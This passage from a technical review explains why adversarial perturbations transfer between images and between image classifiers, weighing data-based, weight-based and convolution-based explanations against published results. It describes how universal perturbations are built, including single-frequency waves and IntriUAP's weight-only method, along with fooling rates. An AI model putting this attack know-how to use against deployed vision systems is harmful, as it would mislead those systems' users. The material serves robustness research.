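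The ellipsoid model also puts the region much too far away. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an l2 budget of 0.1 was enough to fool a natural network on almost half of the images in Paiton and colleagues' test. The model explains why a large region that extends in many directions is closer to a random point than a thin one is, but not why the boundary is so close to real photographs.

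### Why one space shrinks while another grows

The participation ratio describes the directions in which a class region is long, while Liu and Canu's adversarial space contains the directions used to build attacks that move images out of their class regions. The smaller class regions of robust networks therefore need not contradict Liu and Canu's finding that the adversarial space of a natural network is a subset of the larger space learned on a robust one.

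The participation ratio of a class region can easily rise while the number of directions needed to cover the attacks on the whole dataset falls, or the reverse. Classifier A's regions are each half of the space, so they are long in almost every direction, but one direction is enough to attack every input. Suppose instead that a class region is a thin tube around a ten-dimensional sheet, with other classes everywhere outside it. Its participation ratio is about 10, because it is long in only ten directions. The shortest way out is at a right angle to the sheet, and a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,062 orthogonal directions at right angles to the sheet. The shortest way out can differ from image to image, so covering the attacks on the whole dataset may take thousands of directions.

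The singular values fall more slowly on the adversarially trained MNIST network, which also suggests that attacks on a robust network need more directions. Neither measurement determines the distance to the boundary. The tube could be wide enough to make every image robust, or so narrow that an invisible change moves an image outside it. Widening it would raise robust accuracy without reducing the number of directions that lead out.

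## Whether shared directions come from the data or from the model

Adversarial training changes which directions inputs share even though the dataset stays the same, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Canu nevertheless attribute the shared adversarial space to the data, while other researchers point to a network's architecture or starting weights.

Inputs can share a vulnerable direction, and so can networks. A universal perturbation fools one network on many inputs. A perturbation transfers if it also fools a second network, and it may do so on only a single input. If shared directions come from the data, networks trained separately on the same dataset should be vulnerable in similar directions. If they come from the random starting weights, inputs can share a direction on each network, but that direction should differ from network to network. If they come from the architecture,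 networks with the same kinds of layers should be vulnerable in similar directions even after training on different data.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that datasets contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. For labels $y = \pm 1$, and with $f$ scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

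$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

Suppose each input has a label $y$, which is 1 or −1, and two independent, normally distributed values. The first, $x_1$, has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second, $x_2$, has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + 40x_2$ and is right 98.7% of the time, but adversarial perturbations of l2 norm up to 0.2 cut its accuracy to 9%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time, and the same perturbations lower this only to 79%. Using $x_2$ improves accuracy on this data but makes the classifier vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, adversarial training has the same effect as extra noise in every direction, which reduces the weight on $x_2$.

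To look for such features in real images, they devised the test that Park and colleagues later used on universal perturbations. They trained a new network on images perturbed towards another class and labelled as that class. The target class was random in one version of the test and depended on the original class in the other, so that every dog, for example, was perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

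| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, although its figures are the lowest. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that the perturbations contain. In the fixed version, the visible content teaches the network to call dogs cats, which can only lower its accuracy on ordinary dogs, so the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unmodified images.

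Ilyas and colleagues also changed the data while keeping the training method fixed. For each training image $x$, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. A network trained naturally on the altered images had good accuracy and considerable robust accuracy on the original test set. When they used a naturally trained network to alter the images instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Other architectures gave the same results. Vulnerability can therefore depend on the dataset, although making the dataset that reduced it required an adversarially trained network.

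The same features could explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained on ordinary images instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the fixed-target images. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result suggests that the patterns come from the data and that the architecture affects which of them a network learns.

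Some attacks do not exploit such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a network trained on the perturbed images did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

Their evidence is also stronger for sharing between networks than for sharing between inputs, because they computed a separate perturbation for each image. In Park and colleagues' version of the experiment, the new network learned far less from universal perturbations. Predictive patterns in the data therefore explain much of what input-specific attacks exploit, but the directions that work on most inputs need a further explanation.

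### Weights that the data never change

Some directions may be vulnerable because the training data do not vary along them. Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the weights on this pixel keep their random starting values. If an attacker brightens the pixel, those random weights affect the output.

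Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument from a single pixel to every direction perpendicular to the data. Their network is

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each $w_i$ starts with normally distributed entries of variance $1/d$, and each $u_i$ is fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ with $d-\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions. Every update to $w_i$ is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it also lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its starting value.

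For an input in $P$ with $k$ active hidden units, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to $P$ has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If half of the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the bound is 0.47. This is large because the network's output is typically small compared with the length of an input.

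A second theorem gives a perturbation that changes the label:

$$z = -\alpha\, y_0 \sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\hat w_i ,$$

where $y_0 = \pm1$ is the label the network gives to the input. In a high-dimensional space the random vectors $\hat w_i$ are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of $\hat w_i$ with the sum is mostly $\mathrm{sign}(u_i)\|\hat w_i\|^2$. If $y_0 = 1$, the perturbation lowers the input to every unit that votes for the label and raises the input to every unit that votes against it. It does this wherever the input is in $P$, because no input has a component in these directions. The input affects only the sign of $z$ and its length, through $\alpha$. All inputs therefore share one adversarial direction, as with classifier A.

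The second theorem applies only to narrow networks, since it requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and the natural logarithm, that allows at most eight hidden units. The bound on the gradient has no such restriction. Real images also lie only approximately in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little in the others, so training can change the weights in those directions too.

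In this theory, the data determine which directions training leaves unchanged, and the starting weights determine which of these is the shared one. Two networks with different starting weights would therefore have nearly perpendicular shared directions, with a cosine of about 0.02 if 2,765 dimensions are perpendicular to the data. So the theory can explain why universal perturbations work on one network, but not why they transfer to another.

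Starting training with smaller weights or adding a penalty on large weights should also remove these directions. The perpendicular gradient is proportional to the scale of the starting weights. With an l2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ and a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies the weights that training otherwise leaves unchanged by $1-\eta\lambda$. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, 50,000 steps shrink them to 8% of their starting size. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. The decision boundary moved farther away in directions perpendicular to the data's subspace but hardly moved within it.

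This suggests a way to distinguish the theory from that of Ilyas and colleagues, which also allows a network to be very sensitive along directions where the images vary little. Smaller starting weights should remove the sensitivity along a direction that training never touched, but not along one like $x_2$ in the example, which training uses because it predicts the label.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also consider data on curved surfaces. They define codimension as the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the data's surface. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions for moving off the surface. To be robust, the classifier has to be right throughout a tube around the surface, and the tube has as many dimensions as the input space.

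High codimension doesn't by itself make inputs share directions. For example, a circle in three-dimensional space has codimension 2. The direction perpendicular to the circle's plane is the same at every point, but the direction away from the centre changes. A linear subspace has the same perpendicular directions everywhere, so Melamed and colleagues could prove that inputs share one. They leave curved surfaces as an open problem. The classifier matters too, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell find that some learning algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification, are less sensitive to codimension than others.

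### Attack directions computed without a network

If the data determine a shared direction, it should be possible to find one without looking at any network. For linear classifiers, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that this works. Let $w^*$ be the normal of the hyperplane that separates two classes with the widest margin. It can be written as $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other linear classifier that separates the same data, with weights $w$, bias $b$ and smallest score margin $\gamma$,

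$$w^\top w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) \;\ge\; \gamma\sum_i \alpha_i \;>\; 0 .$$

Moving an input with label $y$ along $-y w^*$ therefore lowers its score for the correct label, however the classifier was trained. Charles and colleagues extend this to linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same distribution, and to some two-layer networks. But they count a direction as adversarial if some step along it, however long, changes the predicted label, so the step could turn the input into a real example of the other class.

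Tramèr and colleagues tested an even simpler direction, the difference between the average images of two classes. They trained four kinds of model to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens, then moved every image an l2 distance of 4 towards the other class's average. Some images then showed a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label was still obvious.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, shifted images |
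|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

One vector per class, computed from the data alone, fooled all four models on many images. This is direct evidence that the data can make different inputs and different models share an adversarial direction. But the effect was much weaker on the convolutional network. Tramèr and colleagues' theorem requires that moving an image's pixels towards the other class's average also moves the model's internal features towards that class's average, and the convolutional network did not meet this condition.

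They then altered the digits to show that the data alone don't determine the direction. They set two central pixels in each image to positive or negative values, with opposite signs for a three and equal signs for a seven. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel predicts the label on its own. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the label.

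More than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the linear and the quadratic model on the original digits, but attacks on one did not transfer to the other on the altered digits. The linear model still failed under ordinary gradient perturbations, while fooling the quadratic model required reversing the relation between the two signs. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models. Both had the same training data and took every pixel as input, so the difference came from the functions they could compute.

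### Waves that convolutional networks amplify

A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image. If the input is a regular wave of light and dark stripes, the output is a wave of the same frequency, but its strength and position can change. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) use this to find sensitive directions in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. They prove that for a stack of convolutions with no non-linear steps, and with filters that wrap around the image's edges, the singular vectors can be chosen so that each contains a single frequency. The input direction that the stack amplifies most is then a wave, whatever the weights are.

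Real networks have non-linear steps, so Tsuzuku and Sato tried single waves as universal perturbations. They chose the frequency by counting label changes, without access to the network's weights. The table gives fooling rates for l-infinity budgets of 10 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 30 on MNIST.

| Dataset and perturbation | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
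| CIFAR-10, random noise | 5.0% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10, single wave | 63.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 50.7% |
| MNIST, random noise | 0.1% | 55.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, single wave | 0.4% | 90.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On ImageNet, with perturbation size limited to 10, one wave fooled four networks on 35% to 50% of images, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. The best precomputed perturbations from the 2016 algorithm reached 46% to 65%. Fully connected networks had no comparable weakness to waves on most datasets, which supports the view that the architecture causes the weakness.

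This explanation is incomplete. On MNIST, three of the four convolutional networks were almost immune to the waves, even with three times the budget. Convolution makes waves likely shared directions, but what a network learns from its data determines which frequencies it amplifies and whether that is enough to change a label. Convolution also can't explain why fully connected networks share the class-average direction.

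The wave structure may also explain why a universal perturbation often works with either sign. Shifting a wave by half its period negates it. If a network's label doesn't depend on where an object is, subtracting a wave from a photograph has the same effect as adding it to a shifted copy. Since shifted photographs are about as typical as the originals, the two signs should have similar fooling rates. The boundary near each image could then look curved in the wave's direction, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for universal perturbations.

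### Perturbations built from the weights

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use a network's weights but no images. Their method, IntriUAP, treats the network as a series of linear layers with matrices $W_k$, separated by non-linear steps that cannot enlarge a difference between two inputs. Any amplification of a perturbation must then happen in the linear layers. Let $v_k$ be the direction that layer $k$ amplifies most, its leading right singular vector. IntriUAP looks for the perturbation $\xi$ that solves

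$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_k |\langle \delta_k(\xi), v_k\rangle| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\xi\|_\infty \le 10, \qquad \delta_1 = \xi,\quad \delta_{k+1} = W_k\delta_k .$$

The sum is a compromise, because the first layer may map the perturbation it amplifies most to a direction that the second layer barely amplifies.

The perturbations fooled AlexNet on 94.0% of ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 93.4%, VGG-19 on 92.3%, ResNet-152 on 65.5% and GoogLeNet on 60.4%. With only the first half of the layers, the rate was still 90.0% on AlexNet but fell to 67.1% on VGG-16.

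Yan and Tian conclude that universal perturbations come mainly from flaws in the models. Their results show that the weights contain enough information to find a shared direction, but those weights came from training on ImageNet, so an attack that needs no images at attack time can still exploit something the network learned from images. Running IntriUAP on the same architectures with random weights, or with weights trained on a very different dataset, would show how much the architecture contributes. The search also used some information about the data, since the best results on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 came from starting values based on ImageNet's average colours. Starting from Gaussian noise lowered the rates to 47.8% and 50.5%.

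The perturbations also transferred between networks. One computed from AlexNet's weights fooled GoogLeNet on 56.8% of images, almost as many as the one computed from GoogLeNet's own weights. The two networks were trained separately, so random starting weights can't be the main cause of the shared directions. Perturbations transferred better between similar architectures. One computed from VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 82.2% of images but ResNet-152 on only 35.7%.

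### What transfer between networks measures

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many of the orthogonal directions found on one MNIST network fooled a second one. On average, 24.87 of 44.28 directions transferred for fully connected networks, and 2.24 of 15.18 for convolutional networks. The clipping problem affects these counts too.

Convolutional networks may still share a lot despite their low count. The method fits in as many directions as it can, so each may only just cross the first network's boundary, and a small difference between the networks is enough to keep it from transferring. A single step along the gradient transferred between the same networks 68% of the time.

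High transfer rates can mislead in the opposite way, because a large enough attack can transfer between networks whose vulnerable directions only partly overlap. Along the gradient attack, the boundaries of two fully connected networks were 0.32 apart on average. If both boundaries are flat and at the average distance of 1.64, an attack that uses the full budget of 5 along one network's normal also fools the other, even when the two normals are 70 degrees apart. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that large perturbations can lower accuracy on many networks by damaging the image.

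Controlled changes to the data give better evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. The best attack depends only on the angles between these directions, so two networks with the same angles share their attacks, even if one's internal representation is a rotated copy of the other's. Between networks trained from different random seeds, 98% of attacks transferred when all the features in the data were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. This is probably because correlations favour one arrangement of the features, while without them the arrangement depends on each network's starting weights.

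In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) compared sensitive subspaces directly. They fitted a linear map from the features of each of 14 image networks to brain responses recorded while people looked at photographs. The resulting models predicted the responses about equally well. For each model and image, McNeal and Ratan Murty computed the Jacobian of 50 predicted responses and took the span of its singular vectors. They compared these spans between models using the cosine between the leading directions, the share of one model's leading direction that lay in the other's span, and the average cosine of the angles between the two spans.

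All three measures were low for naturally trained networks, and the cosine between their leading directions was close to zero. Adversarially trained networks overlapped more with one another but only modestly with the natural ones. Attacks on natural networks, limited to an l2 norm of 5, also transferred poorly. An ImageNet perturbation that changes every value by 10 brightness levels is about three times as long, so the low transfer is compatible with the much higher rates for universal perturbations.

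The greater overlap among robust networks may be partly due to their shared architecture. They were all ResNet-50s adversarially trained at different strengths, whereas the natural networks had many architectures and several kinds of training. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds strong transfer between robust networks even when their architectures differ, and weak transfer between a robust and a non-robust network with the same architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer more widely, and attributes this to those networks' use of general visual features. These findings are compatible with the slower fall in singular values after adversarial training on MNIST, because robust networks can share vulnerable directions on each image even when those directions differ from image to image.

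The more important cause can depend on the attack. In tests on detectors of faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that for one attack, transfer depended more on a shared base architecture, and for another, on shared pretraining and training data.

### Which findings each explanation covers

| Proposed cause | Sharing between inputs | Sharing between networks | Findings it doesn't explain |
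|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive but fragile patterns in the data | Partly | Yes, if the networks learn the same patterns | How little a new network learns from universal perturbations |
| Difference between class averages | Yes, within a class | Yes, for nearly linear models | The altered digits; the resistance of convolutional networks |
| Weights that training leaves untouched | Yes, apart from the sign | No | Transfer of universal perturbations |
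| Convolution | Yes | Yes, between convolutional networks | Immunity on MNIST; sharing in fully connected networks |

For universal perturbations on ImageNet, the best-supported explanation combines data and architecture. Convolution favours certain patterns, and training on photographs makes the network respond strongly to some of them. How much each contributes is still unknown, because the networks in these transfer tests were all convolutional and all trained on ImageNet. To separate the two, researchers could train convolutional networks and vision transformers on each of two unrelated image collections, then compare the spans of their leading singular vectors. If the data matter more, the spans should overlap more between different architectures trained on the same collection than between networks of the same type trained on different collections, and the reverse should hold if the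 architecture matters more.
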